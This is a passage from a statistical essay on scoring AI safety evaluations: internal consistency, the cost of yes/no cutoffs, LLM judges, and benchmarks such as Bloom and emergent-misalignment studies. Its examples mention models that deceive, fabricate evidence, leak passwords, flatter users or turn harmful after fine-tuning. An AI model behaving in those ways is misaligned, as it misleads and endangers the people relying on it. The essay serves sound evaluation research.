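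Something similar could happen in a safety evaluation that covers both well-behaved models and badly broken ones. If all the checklist items concern moderate deception, most transcripts will score near 0 or near 10. KR-20 will be high because the checklist easily separates honest from deceptive transcripts, but the scores will do little to distinguish the worst deceptive transcripts from the rest.

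### Lord's reply

Frederic Lord replied to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954; published in *Psychological Bulletin*, 1955). He objected that the ordinary correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, while the relation between ability and test scores is a curve. Part of the apparent loss of validity therefore comes from fitting a line to a curve. Lord reported that the paradox still occurs when a curve is used instead, but over a smaller range.

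The repeated checklist shows why fitting a curve can't completely remove the paradox. An evaluator has to estimate deceptiveness from the total, and the checklist gives only two totals, 0 and 10. Any curve the evaluator fits can therefore give only two estimates, and the correlation with deceptiveness stays at 0.80. A curve that jumps from 0 to 10 at the median would predict every total perfectly, but only for someone who already knew how deceptive each transcript was.

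Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. His 1952 monograph had shown why it should be rare. When about half the people pass each item, the curve is nearly straight unless the items correlate far more strongly than they usually do. In the table above, for example, the true total still correlates with deceptiveness at 0.98 when the items correlate at 0.3.

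The same monograph notes that the curve can become quite noticeable when far more or far fewer than half the people pass. This exception matters for safety evaluations because serious misbehavior usually appears in far fewer than half the transcripts. If ten items of equal severity each get a yes on only 5% of transcripts, the correlation with deceptiveness peaks at about 0.63 under Lord's formulas, when KR-20 is only about 0.7. The correlation falls to 0.47 if the ten items are identical. So when failures are rare, the paradox can begin at levels of internal consistency that most researchers would consider ordinary.

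But that correlation is a bad guide if the evaluator only wants to find the worst 5%, since ten accurate items at exactly that level of severity would find all of them. Lord's main point was that any single validity coefficient averages over everyone who takes the test, even though the test can be excellent for some of them and useless for others. He thought the basic question was how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person. In the monograph he measured this by the slope of the expected score at a given level of ability, divided by the standard deviation of scores among people at that level.

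By that measure, a test that only has to pass or fail people should use items whose difficulty is matched to the dividing line. Lord showed that such a test discriminates best at the line when a person exactly there has an even chance of answering each item correctly. To award a single scholarship to the best of 100 candidates, he recommended items that the two best candidates would each answer correctly about half the time, rather than items that only one or two people in the group could answer. Gulliksen had thought it undesirable for scores to pile up at the two ends, but Lord welcomed this in pass/fail tests because it leaves few people close to the line.

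If a company will withhold a model only for fabricating evidence, its evaluators should write most of their items about borderline cases of fabrication. The company can make that decision even if the total score doesn't distinguish vague summaries from plain falsehoods. But it would need that distinction to tell whether a new version of the model was becoming more deceptive in ways that fell short of fabrication.

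Items of equal severity still need to differ in content. *Constructing Validity* (Clark and Watson, 1995), a guide to writing psychological scales, gives the example of three differently worded statements about feeling nervous at parties and other big gatherings. Almost everyone will agree with all three or with none, so together they reveal little more than one of them would. Clark and Watson recommend correlations between items of 0.15 to 0.50, lower for broad traits and higher for narrow ones. They also see no need to raise alpha much above 0.80.

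Evaluators can also increase reliability without making items more alike. If the items in the table correlate at 0.3, going from ten items to 100 raises KR-20 and also raises validity from 0.88 to 0.97. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) compared 889 datasets and found that longer tests were more reliable, but that the gain was about half what the textbook formula predicts, because the added items in real tests are more varied. Tests with more response categories were also more reliable, which favors graded scores.

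### Agreement between items and agreement between raters

The paradox concerns agreement between items, while the case against maximizing agreement in safety evaluations concerns agreement between raters. If each rater fills in a grid with a row for every transcript and a column for every checklist item, internal consistency depends on how similar the columns are within one rater's grid, and rater agreement depends on whether two raters' grids match.

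Two raters who made no mistakes would have a kappa of 1 on every item of the graded deception checklist, and their totals would correlate with deceptiveness at 0.97. They would also agree perfectly on the repeated checklist, where the correlation is 0.80. The paradox explains this difference between the checklists, but it gives no reason to think that the raters' agreement lowered the correlation.

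There is an exception when the evaluator uses votes as a score. Suppose ten LLM judges each answer "Was the reply deceptive?", and the evaluator treats the number of yes votes as a measure of how deceptive it was. The judges then correspond to the items in Tucker's argument, and the table above applies to them directly. If they always agree, the only possible scores are 0 and 10, but if they waver independently on borderline replies, the count shows roughly how close each reply is to the border. Making the judges agree more would raise validity only until their votes correlated at about 0.5, and would lower it after that. This also holds for one judge that answers the same question ten times, provided its errors vary between answers.

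Even here, the evaluator has better options than keeping the judges inconsistent. Equally careful judges could give graded scores or answer several questions about different levels of severity.

### What internal consistency shows about a judge

Some researchers have begun to report internal consistency for LLM judges, but it is not a measure of the judge. To show why, Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Because Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, the gold labels had no annotation errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present.

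On the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 using those verdicts and 0.523 using the gold labels. A perfect judge would have matched the gold labels and scored almost the same, so the low coefficient is not a sign of a poor judge. It is low because Zhu put a random selection of claims into each answer, so knowing that one claim is present does little to predict whether another is.

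The near-tie is partly a coincidence. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, and if those errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors tended to occur in the same answers, which pushed the coefficient back up. The sample is also only 13 questions, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from about −0.07 to 0.07.

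In Zhu's simulations, the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7% while KR-20 rose from 0.01, when every answer contained the same number of claims, to 0.68, when the numbers differed widely. KR-20 stayed at about 0.45 when Zhu doubled the judge's error rate from 10% to 20% and also made the answers more varied. An evaluator therefore can't infer the judge's accuracy from KR-20. Measuring accuracy requires gold labels, and Zhu recommends publishing the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. In his test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

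In another of Zhu's results, the judge's totals had a reliability of 0.52 but correlated with the gold totals at 0.92, above the square-root limit of 0.72. That limit applies only when the errors in the two sets of totals are unrelated. KR-20 counts everything specific to a single item as error, and both sets of totals come from the same ten items, so they share most of what it counts as error.

Whether low internal consistency matters therefore depends on what the evaluator wants the total score to mean. If the rubric is a complete list of what the evaluator cares about, as in a check for ten specific forbidden actions, the items don't need to correlate. If the items are a sample of the many ways a model might deceive, low internal consistency means a different ten items could have produced quite a different ranking of the transcripts.

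### When the paradox applies to rubrics

The attenuation paradox can affect a rubric when its items correlate strongly and mostly concern the same level of severity, and an evaluator adds them up and treats the total as a matter of degree. It doesn't affect a rubric of ten unrelated requirements, or one that an evaluator uses only to divide transcripts at a single cutoff.

Evaluators can cause this problem themselves when they raise KR-20 by dropping the items that correlate least with the total score, which is a common method. In a deception rubric, an item about destroying records may be among them, because the answer is "no" for nearly every transcript, including most of the deceptive ones. Dropping it makes the rubric more consistent but removes the distinction between serious deception and the worst deception. Selecting items by how well judges agree on them would have this effect only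 if judges agreed less on the items about extreme behavior.

A judge can also create the problem even with a well-designed rubric. If it forms an overall impression that a reply is deceptive and then answers yes to every item, it turns the graded checklist into the repeated one. A reply that only left something out will score almost as high as one that fabricated evidence. Two judges with this habit could agree closely, and KR-20 would be high too. Zhu's method can catch this on a sample of transcripts with gold labels. If KR-20 is much higher on the judge's verdicts than on the gold labels, the judge is probably not treating the items as separate questions.

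## How much information a yes/no score discards

Premise 3 is that yes/no scoring discards information about the behavior. This is trivially true when an evaluator converts graded scores to pass or fail at a threshold, since a "fail" could have been a 4 or a 5. But the lost detail matters only if the evaluator could have learned something from it. Psychologists and medical statisticians have worked out how much a threshold weakens a score's correlation with other variables, such as user complaints. The loss is moderate when the threshold divides the transcripts evenly and severe when it flags only a few of them.

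### The formula

Suppose an evaluator has graded scores for how severe the misbehavior in each transcript was. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator counts the highest-scoring share p of the transcripts as failures and the remaining share q as passes. MacCallum and colleagues give the effect on the score's correlation with any outcome:

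correlation after the cut = d × correlation before the cut

d = h / √(p × q)

Here h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996) derives the multiplier for a cut at the median, and the same two steps work for any other cut.

The first step is to find the correlation between the graded score and its yes/no version, coded 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Because the graded scores average 0, the covariance is the integral of the score times the normal density above the cut, which equals h. The standard deviations are 1 for the graded score and √(p × q) for the yes/no score, so the correlation is h / √(p × q), or d.

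The second step assumes that the outcome rises linearly with the graded score, apart from a remainder independent of that score. The yes/no score depends only on the graded score, so it is also independent of the remainder and is related to the outcome only through the graded score. Its correlation with the outcome therefore equals its correlation with the graded score times the graded score's correlation with the outcome.

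| Share of transcripts flagged | h | d | Yes/no scores needed to match 100 graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.80 | about 160 |
| 20% | 0.280 | 0.70 | about 200 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 0.47 | about 450 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.27 | about 1,400 |

The last column is 100 divided by the square of d, a good approximation for weak correlations. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who devised kappa, described the loss in terms of sample size in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983). MacCallum and colleagues work through a case with 50 people and a true correlation of 0.40. With the full scores, a study has an 84% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. A median split lowers the correlation to 0.32 and the chance to 63%. A study with full scores would need only 32 people to have the same 63% chance, so the split wastes 36% of the sample.

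The formula applies to the observed scores, including their noise. If a graded score correlates with complaints at only 0.3 because the raters were careless, splitting it into yes/no at the median lowers the correlation to 0.24. The split also makes noisy scores less reliable.

Comparing a yes/no score with yes/no gold labels can hide the loss. Vargha and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated variables stay perfectly correlated after both are cut at the median, so Cohen was wrong to think that cutting both would apply the multiplier twice, giving 0.64. If a judge's severity scores correlate at 0.95 with an expert's, cutting only the judge's scores lowers the correlation to 0.76, but cutting the expert's as well raises it to 0.80. Both sets of scores now lack the same detail, so comparing them can't show that it is missing.

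### Why rare failures cost so much

Counting failures is also an inefficient way to compare two models. Suppose one model's replies are consistently worse than another's by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the better model fails in 5% of transcripts, the worse one fails in about 6.1%. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, the difference in average scores is 2.2 times its standard error, which would usually count as evidence of a real difference. The difference in failure rates is only 1.1 times its standard error, so an evaluator would probably attribute it to chance.

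When transcripts get slightly worse, the failure rate changes only if some cross the threshold, and few are close enough to do so. The others have also become worse, but the evaluator gives them the same pass or fail score as before.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Larger samples can make up for lost precision, but they can't restore detail the evaluator discarded. For example, two coding agents might each report on 100 finished tasks. A rater scores every report for deception from 1 to 5, and the evaluator counts a 4 or 5 as a failure.

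| Score | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 85 | 50 |
| 2 | Leaves out a minor fact | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | Vague enough to mislead the user | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | States a falsehood | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | Fabricates evidence | 0 | 4 |
| | **Failure rate** | **5%** | **5%** |

Model B is more deceptive than Model A, although their failure rates are the same. Four of Model B's five failures involve fabricated evidence, and none of Model A's do. Model B also misleads the user in 25 reports that narrowly pass. Its average score is 1.89, against 1.25 for Model A, a difference of about five standard errors. An evaluator who looked only at failure rates would conclude that the models are equally deceptive, and testing 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would only make the evaluator more certain of this.

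The near-failures matter because conditions change. If harder tasks moved every report below 5 up by one level, Model A's failure rate would stay at 5% and Model B's would rise to 30%. Psychiatric diagnosis offers a parallel. Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022), in *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, cite long-term studies in which people just short of a diagnosis were often substantially distressed and more likely than others to meet the full criteria later. Evaluators could test whether near-failures also predict later failures in AI models, but only if they have kept the graded scores.

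An average alone would not be enough either. A third model with 11 reports at level 1 and 89 at level 2 would also average 1.89, although its worst reports only left out a minor fact. Evaluators can avoid both problems by publishing the number of transcripts at each level next to the failure rate.

### How many levels are enough

Most of the loss disappears with a few more levels. If the levels contain equal shares of a normal distribution, the multiplier is 0.80 for two levels, 0.89 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.97 for ten. The third level adds more than the next seven together. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likewise write that grouping a variable into four or five categories can lose little information. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Beyond the median split* (2015), advises researchers who insist on grouping a variable to use three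 groups instead of two, although he would rather keep the original scores.

A third level helps even more when failures are rare. If an evaluator flags 5% of transcripts as failures and another 15% as near-failures, scoring the three levels 0, 1 and 2 raises the multiplier from 0.47 to 0.71. Nearly all of the gain comes from the lower threshold, since a single cut at 20% would give 0.70. But the three-level score also distinguishes failures from near-failures, which the single cut would group together.

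These figures assume that raters can use the extra levels as accurately as the first two. Evidence from people is fairly encouraging. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave 3,434 junior high school students a career-interest questionnaire in ten response formats. Reliability generally rose with the number of options, but the gains began to shrink at about seven or eight. However, the students were rating their own interests, which is a different task from judging whether someone else's reply is deceptive.

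### Losses in real data

The largest body of evidence comes from psychiatry, where researchers measure the same problems both as diagnoses and as degrees of severity. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011) compared the two kinds of measure in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, which reports two meta-analyses covering 58 studies and 59,575 participants. They estimated that switching from a categorical to a continuous measure would increase reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. The gain in validity appeared across all types of sample and forms of psychopathology, and was large enough to almost halve the sample a typical study needs.

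The formula predicts a loss of about this size. A 37% gain in validity means the categorical measures kept 1/1.37, or 73%, of the continuous measures' validity, and d is also 0.73 when a cut flags about a quarter of the sample. The two gains also bear on premise 4, which weighs lost detail against lost noise. By the square-root formula, a 15% gain in reliability would raise validity by only about 7%, so most of the 37% seems to come from detail the categories left out. This inference is rough because the figures are averages over different studies, and some diagnoses differ from the continuous scales in more than the number of levels.

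A medical example shows a smaller loss. Altman and Royston describe a model that predicts how patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, will fare. One predictor is bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. The model explained 31% more of the variability in the data when it used patients' actual bilirubin levels than when it used only whether each level was above or below the median. The formula would give 57% more for a single normally distributed predictor, but it is only a rough guide here because bilirubin levels are strongly skewed.

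Evaluators often score each rubric item yes or no and then turn the total into a pass or a fail. Lahey and colleagues report the effect of both steps on parents' ratings of depression in 288 children. The parents rated nine symptoms from 0 to 3 twice, one or two weeks apart. The totals had a retest reliability of 0.83, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers reduced each symptom to present or absent. For a yes/no diagnosis, kappa was 0.44, which isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. Only about 35% of the children who met the criteria the first time met them again the second time.

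A small validation study can easily make yes/no scores look more informative than graded ones. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population in which the true correlation was 0.30. In 24% of the samples, a median split raised the correlation by chance. With 300 cases, this happened in only 4%. An evaluator who checks a judge on 50 transcripts and finds that pass/fail scores track complaints better than graded scores has learned little about which kind of score is better.

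The risk is greater if the evaluator tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the most impressive result. Altman and Royston warn that this exaggerates the difference between the groups and often produces a significant result where no real difference exists. In a more detailed study of the cirrhosis data in 2006, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei also found that choosing a threshold from the data leads to serious bias. Evaluators can guard against this bias by fixing the threshold before they see any scores.

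### The dispute over median splits

Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of median splits. They accept that a split makes real effects harder to detect, but say researchers can compensate by collecting more data. They consider false effects a more serious problem, and ran simulations to find out when a split produces them.

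The first simulation used two variables to predict an outcome and split one of them at the median. When the two predictors were uncorrelated, the split reduced the estimated effect of the split variable from 0.300 to 0.240 and left the other predictor's effect unchanged. When the predictors correlated at 0.5, the other predictor's effect rose from 0.199 to 0.242, because the analysis attributed part of the split variable's effect to it. In the second simulation, the other predictor was a randomly assigned experimental condition, and the split created no false effects. The researchers concluded that a median split is "as good as a continuous variable" in such experiments.

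Their own first simulation counts against this conclusion, since splitting a variable weakened its effect by a fifth even when the predictors were uncorrelated. Two teams of critics replied in the same journal. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false-positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputed the conceptual arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) argued that researchers should analyze the unsplit variable even when Iacobucci and colleagues' assumptions are true, because splitting has many avoidable drawbacks. In a rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues repeated that splits are acceptable when the predictors are uncorrelated.

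The main remaining argument for splitting scores into two groups, despite the lost statistical power, is that many readers find it easier to compare a high group with a low group than to interpret a regression slope. In a letter that Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, McClelland responded that a researcher can fit a line to the full scores and multiply its slope by the difference between the two groups' average scores. The result is still a difference between a high group and a low group, but it has less random error than one calculated from the split. An evaluator could use this method to report how many more complaints the more sycophantic half of the replies attracts.

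A safety evaluation could meet some of the conditions in the defense. An evaluator studying whether sycophantic replies lead users to make worse decisions could split only the sycophancy score and randomly assign which users see a warning, so that the warning is uncorrelated with sycophancy. But the evaluator would probably also want to control for the length of the reply, and can't randomize that after the model has written it. If longer replies are more sycophantic, splitting the sycophancy score would make length look more harmful than it is.

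The condition that the groups be about equal in size is harder to meet. A threshold for serious misbehavior might flag 5% of transcripts, while a median split always flags half, however well or badly the model behaves. A more basic difference is that Iacobucci and colleagues split a predictor into two categories and kept the outcome continuous, while safety evaluators comparing models or prompts usually split the outcome.

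Collecting more data is the easiest condition for a safety evaluation to meet, because running another thousand conversations usually costs far less than recruiting another thousand patients. Evidence from medicine suggests that researchers still don't collect enough. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomized trials, two thirds of which had yes/no outcomes. The yes/no trials had larger samples on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some yes/no outcomes, such as death, don't come from cutting a numerical score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting.

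### Where the formula stops applying

MacCallum and colleagues report Cohen's view that departures from normality change these losses only slightly unless the departures are extreme. In safety evaluations they often are, because most transcripts are harmless and a few are very bad. Suppose severity follows an exponential distribution, with most transcripts close to zero and a few much higher. The first step of the derivation then gives a multiplier of 0.69 when 5% of transcripts are flagged, compared with 0.47 for a normal distribution. When 1% are flagged, the multipliers are 0.46 and 0.27.

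The loss is smaller because the few bad transcripts account for much of the variation in severity, and the yes/no cutoff separates them from the rest. The same effect appears in the two coding agents' 200 reports, where the yes/no score flags only 5% of reports but correlates with the five-point score at 0.68. The table for the normal distribution therefore probably overstates how much information is lost by counting rare, serious failures. Even so, the yes/no score lost too much information to show any difference between the two agents.

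The formula also assumes that the outcome rises in a straight line with severity. Suppose instead that users lose work whenever a deception is serious enough to cross the threshold, and never otherwise. The yes/no score then correlates perfectly with the harm, while the graded score's correlation with it is only d, which is 0.47 if the scores are normally distributed and 5% of transcripts cross the threshold. An evaluator who kept the graded scores could find the threshold by plotting them against the harm, and could then convert them to yes/no scores.

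The correlation covers the whole range of severity, while pass/fail decisions of the kind Lord discussed depend on a single point in that range. The formula also treats differences between scores on the same side of the cut as real. If deception were a true category with no degrees, those differences would be only error, and splitting the scores at the right point would remove it.

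## Is misbehavior a category or a matter of degree?

An agent told to keep a password secret either prints it or doesn't. If one rater gives the leak an 8 out of 10 and another gives it a 9 because they use the scale differently, the difference comes from the raters, not the transcript. A yes/no score would discard only this rater error, so premise 3 (that yes/no scoring discards information about the behavior) would be false for password leaks.

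Yes/no scoring is best justified when the property is categorical, meaning that transcripts fall into two groups and don't differ by degree within them, and when the threshold puts nearly every transcript in the right group. *Taxometrics* (Ruscio, 2015) describes the statistical methods that Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed to test whether a property is categorical. These methods test the property itself and not the form of the scores, since raters can give yes/no scores for any property or score a categorical one from 1 to 10.

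### When a cut removes error

Suppose raters score transcripts for password leaks, and the average score is three points higher for transcripts with a leak than for those without. Within each group, scores differ only because of rating error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows how strongly each kind of score correlates with whether the password leaked.

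| | Half the transcripts leak | 5% leak |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Yes/no, cut midway between the groups | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Yes/no, cut one point higher | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Yes/no, cut one point lower | 0.72 | 0.31 |

If each transcript either leaks or doesn't, splitting the graded scores at a threshold helps only a little when half the transcripts leak. It helps much more when leaks are rare, because about two thirds of the variation in the scores is then rating error among harmless transcripts, and a high threshold removes nearly all of it. For a property that varies by degree, splitting the scores loses more information when few transcripts are flagged. A threshold that flags 5% of them keeps only 47% of a normally distributed score's correlation with an outcome. Whether misbehavior is a category therefore matters most for the rare, serious failures that worry evaluators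 most.

The second condition matters just as much. When half the transcripts leak, moving the cut by one point in either direction makes the yes/no score worse than the graded one. When 5% leak, a cut that is too low hurts the yes/no score far more than one that is too high. Even if leaking is a true category, the graded score can still be better. If the two groups were only two points apart and equally common, the graded score would correlate with leaking at 0.71 and the best yes/no score at 0.68.

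Researchers who cut their scores in two have given other reasons too. In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked 66 researchers who had published articles using dichotomized variables why they had used them, and asked 53 authors from the journal *Psychological Methods* when a dichotomized measure might perform better. The answers fell into three broad groups, which they examined by argument and by simulation. Continuous measures did better in most simulated conditions and never did substantially worse, though dichotomized measures matched or beat them in some situations. For the justifications they couldn't simulate, they found that other techniques could deal with the problem without dichotomizing.

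The advantage of 0.21 in the table's second column (0.76 against 0.55) is larger than their results suggest, but it assumes that the behavior has no degrees and that the threshold is well placed. *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, another critique of the practice, accepts cutting in only two cases, one of which is a highly skewed variable. Scores for serious misbehavior are often highly skewed, but skew doesn't show that there are two groups, since incomes are also skewed and vary continuously.

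### Occurrence, severity and confidence

A score of 5 out of 10 for deception can mean that the rater is certain the agent told a minor lie, or that the rater thinks there is a 50% chance it told a terrible one. A single scale often mixes whether the act occurred, how severe it was and how sure the rater is. Whether the act occurred can be a matter of category even when its severity is a matter of degree, and a rater can be unsure about either.

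A scoring formula can give partial misbehavior the same score as a case the judge is unsure about. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark for misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Its LLM judges score replies from 0 for the strongest misbehavior to 100 for full alignment, with 50 for a partial case. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A reply therefore gets a 50 if the judge is certain it is a partial case, but also if the judge puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100.

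The benchmark counts scores below 30 as misaligned. If a judge puts 65% of its probability on the worst score and 35% on a perfect one, the result is 35 and the reply passes, while a reply the judge confidently scores at 25 fails. Domingues and colleagues set aside replies for which the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on valid scores and refusals combined. This catches only cases where the judge can't use the scale, so it misses those where the judge splits its probability between the two ends of the scale.

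Whether an agent leaked a password is nearly a yes/no question, because a program can search the transcript for the exact string. Evaluators still need a rule for borderline cases, such as an agent that reveals all but the last two characters or hints that the password is the user's birthday. Severity varies widely, since the password might open an empty test account or a hospital's records. An evaluator can first record whether each transcript contains a leak, then score severity only for those that do.

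A false statement told knowingly is a category in principle, but identifying one requires showing that the statement was false and that the model had the correct answer. The second is hard to show. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that results people often read as strategic deception may instead reflect role-play or surface cues in the prompt. They also audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark with a claimed 97.1% agreement with humans, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer. A rater given such a prompt needs a "can't tell" option, which neither a yes/no question nor a severity scale provides.

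Narrowing the question can make it clearer whether misbehavior occurred. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies how rewarding misbehavior affects models trained to have a particular character. It computes its lie rate using only those cases from MASK, a benchmark of lying, in which the prompt pressures the model to contradict a fact that the model knows or the prompt supplies. This leaves out lies about matters where nobody has established what the model believes.

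Praise runs from tact through generosity to flattery without an obvious break, so even deciding whether sycophancy occurred requires a threshold. The reply about the restaurant is sycophantic under some reasonable thresholds and not under others. Other forms of sycophancy are closer to categories. In several of the EMERGE sycophancy tests, a user asserts a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and the judge checks the reply against the correct answer. The model either keeps the right answer or gives it up, though some replies hedge. But a model could pass all of these tests and still praise every bad business plan.

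A model might partly comply with a harmful request, for example by refusing to explain how to break into a building's alarm system and then describing two of the five steps. It may have given some usable help, but how much is a separate question. Counting steps won't answer it, because one of the two might be the only difficult one. A rater who knows nothing about alarms may also be sure that the model complied but unsure whether the instructions work. Domingues and colleagues report refusals separately from misaligned replies, so at least a fall in refusals won't go unnoticed.

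A set of category questions can also record degrees. The judge in *It's Just a Small Weapon* tags each answer with types of misalignment, such as harmful activities or political extremism, and marks each as overt, concealed or subtle. The researchers count an answer as egregious if it has an overt or concealed tag from a list of six serious types, and otherwise as subtle if it has a milder tag. This produces a three-level score and a record of why each answer received it, but doesn't record how sure the judge was.

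### Bloom's cutoff at 7

Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, scores behavior on a scale but bases its headline figure on a yes/no cutoff. A researcher describes a behavior, and language models write scenarios meant to draw it out, play them through with the model under test, and score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behavior it contains. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, though the tool can also report the average score. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. They generated three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behavior.

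The researchers checked the judges by labeling 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and comparing their scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-OSS-120B was the weakest at 0.23, according to Anthropic's announcement of the tool. The top two models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging prompts partly by studying those models' mistakes.

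The researchers then grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labelers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one, the transcript was very technical or they interpreted borderline behavior differently. Since the headline rate depends on a threshold, the researchers cared more about agreement at the extremes than along the whole scale.

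This argument is sound when most transcripts score near the extremes. But the cutoff is between 6 and 7, at the edge of the group where agreement was weaker. If the judge gives a transcript a 7 and a person gives it a 6, they disagree on the yes/no score, while a 1 and a 6 count as agreement. A model whose transcripts nearly all score 1 or 10 would have almost the same rate under any cutoff, but if they cluster at 6 and 7, small differences in how the judge scores could put the rate near zero or near 100%. The number of transcripts at each score would show which situation applies.

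The judges differed greatly in how consistently they scored the same transcript. When each scored 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5 changed its scores much more, particularly on transcripts with higher average scores. A transcript near the cutoff could therefore get the same verdict every time from one judge but varying verdicts from another, although consistent scores aren't necessarily correct.

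In a separate test, Isha Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very low or very high average scores gave similar results each time, while those with middling averages varied most. They found the same pattern when they compared slightly altered versions of ten scenarios. They concluded that small differences in the interaction could push a middling scenario toward a high or a low score.

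It is tempting to infer that the model either misbehaves or doesn't, and that a middling average only mixes the two outcomes. But part of the pattern follows from the scale having ends. If the average score is m on a scale from 1 to 10, then

largest possible standard deviation = √((m − 1) × (10 − m))

On a 1-to-10 scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 4.5 for an average of 5.5, about 2.1 for an average of 9.5, and 0 for an average of 10. Scores can therefore vary more in scenarios with averages near the middle of the scale than in those near the ends, whether misbehavior is a category or a matter of degree.

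The individual scores would be more informative. Five runs that score 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9 have the same average, 4.8, as five that score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The first set looks like a behavior that switches on and off, and the second like one that varies by degree. The scores in both sets vary more than those of a scenario that always scores 1. With the cutoff at 7, the elicitation rate is 40% for the first set and zero for the second.

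Even two clear clusters of scores wouldn't prove that there are two distinct kinds of transcript. The clusters could appear because some scenarios apply strong pressure and others almost none, or because of how the judge uses the scale. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini put 81% of its scores at 0 or 10 on a ten-point alignment scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 put 39% there for the same answers. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.60, so they partly agreed about which answers were worse. An evaluator who saw only GPT-4.1-mini's scores might conclude that misalignment is binary, when the judge just rarely gives scores in between.

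A cutoff can still detect large differences in behavior, even if the behavior is a matter of degree. Isha Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery, and compared their elicitation rates with those of the same models without the instructions. The rates separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts for that trait, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

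### The emergent-misalignment threshold

Research on emergent misalignment depends even more heavily on a cutoff. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the first demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. An LLM judge usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also applies thresholds to two such scores.

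The second threshold keeps incoherent answers from counting as misaligned, but it also means that the rate can fall either because the model gives fewer misaligned answers or because its answers become less coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a model's internal activity in a direction linked to misalignment. As the dose increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose and the text stayed fluent. At the next dose, the text fell apart and the rate dropped because few answers were coherent enough to count. A reader who saw only the yes/no result, without the coherence figures, could mistake this drop for recovery.

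In 2026, Vansh Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and different treatments of scores exactly at the threshold, and the measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The choice between "below 30" and "30 or below" can matter a good deal if a judge favors round numbers. They also point out that many studies use prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful", which may bias the judge.

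*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* shows a wider spread among judges for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On the same 400 answers, with the same thresholds, GPT-4o classified 9.85% as misaligned, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 5.75%, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.50%. An earlier paper had reported about 21.5% for the same fine-tuned model, but it used different answers, so the judge alone doesn't explain that gap.

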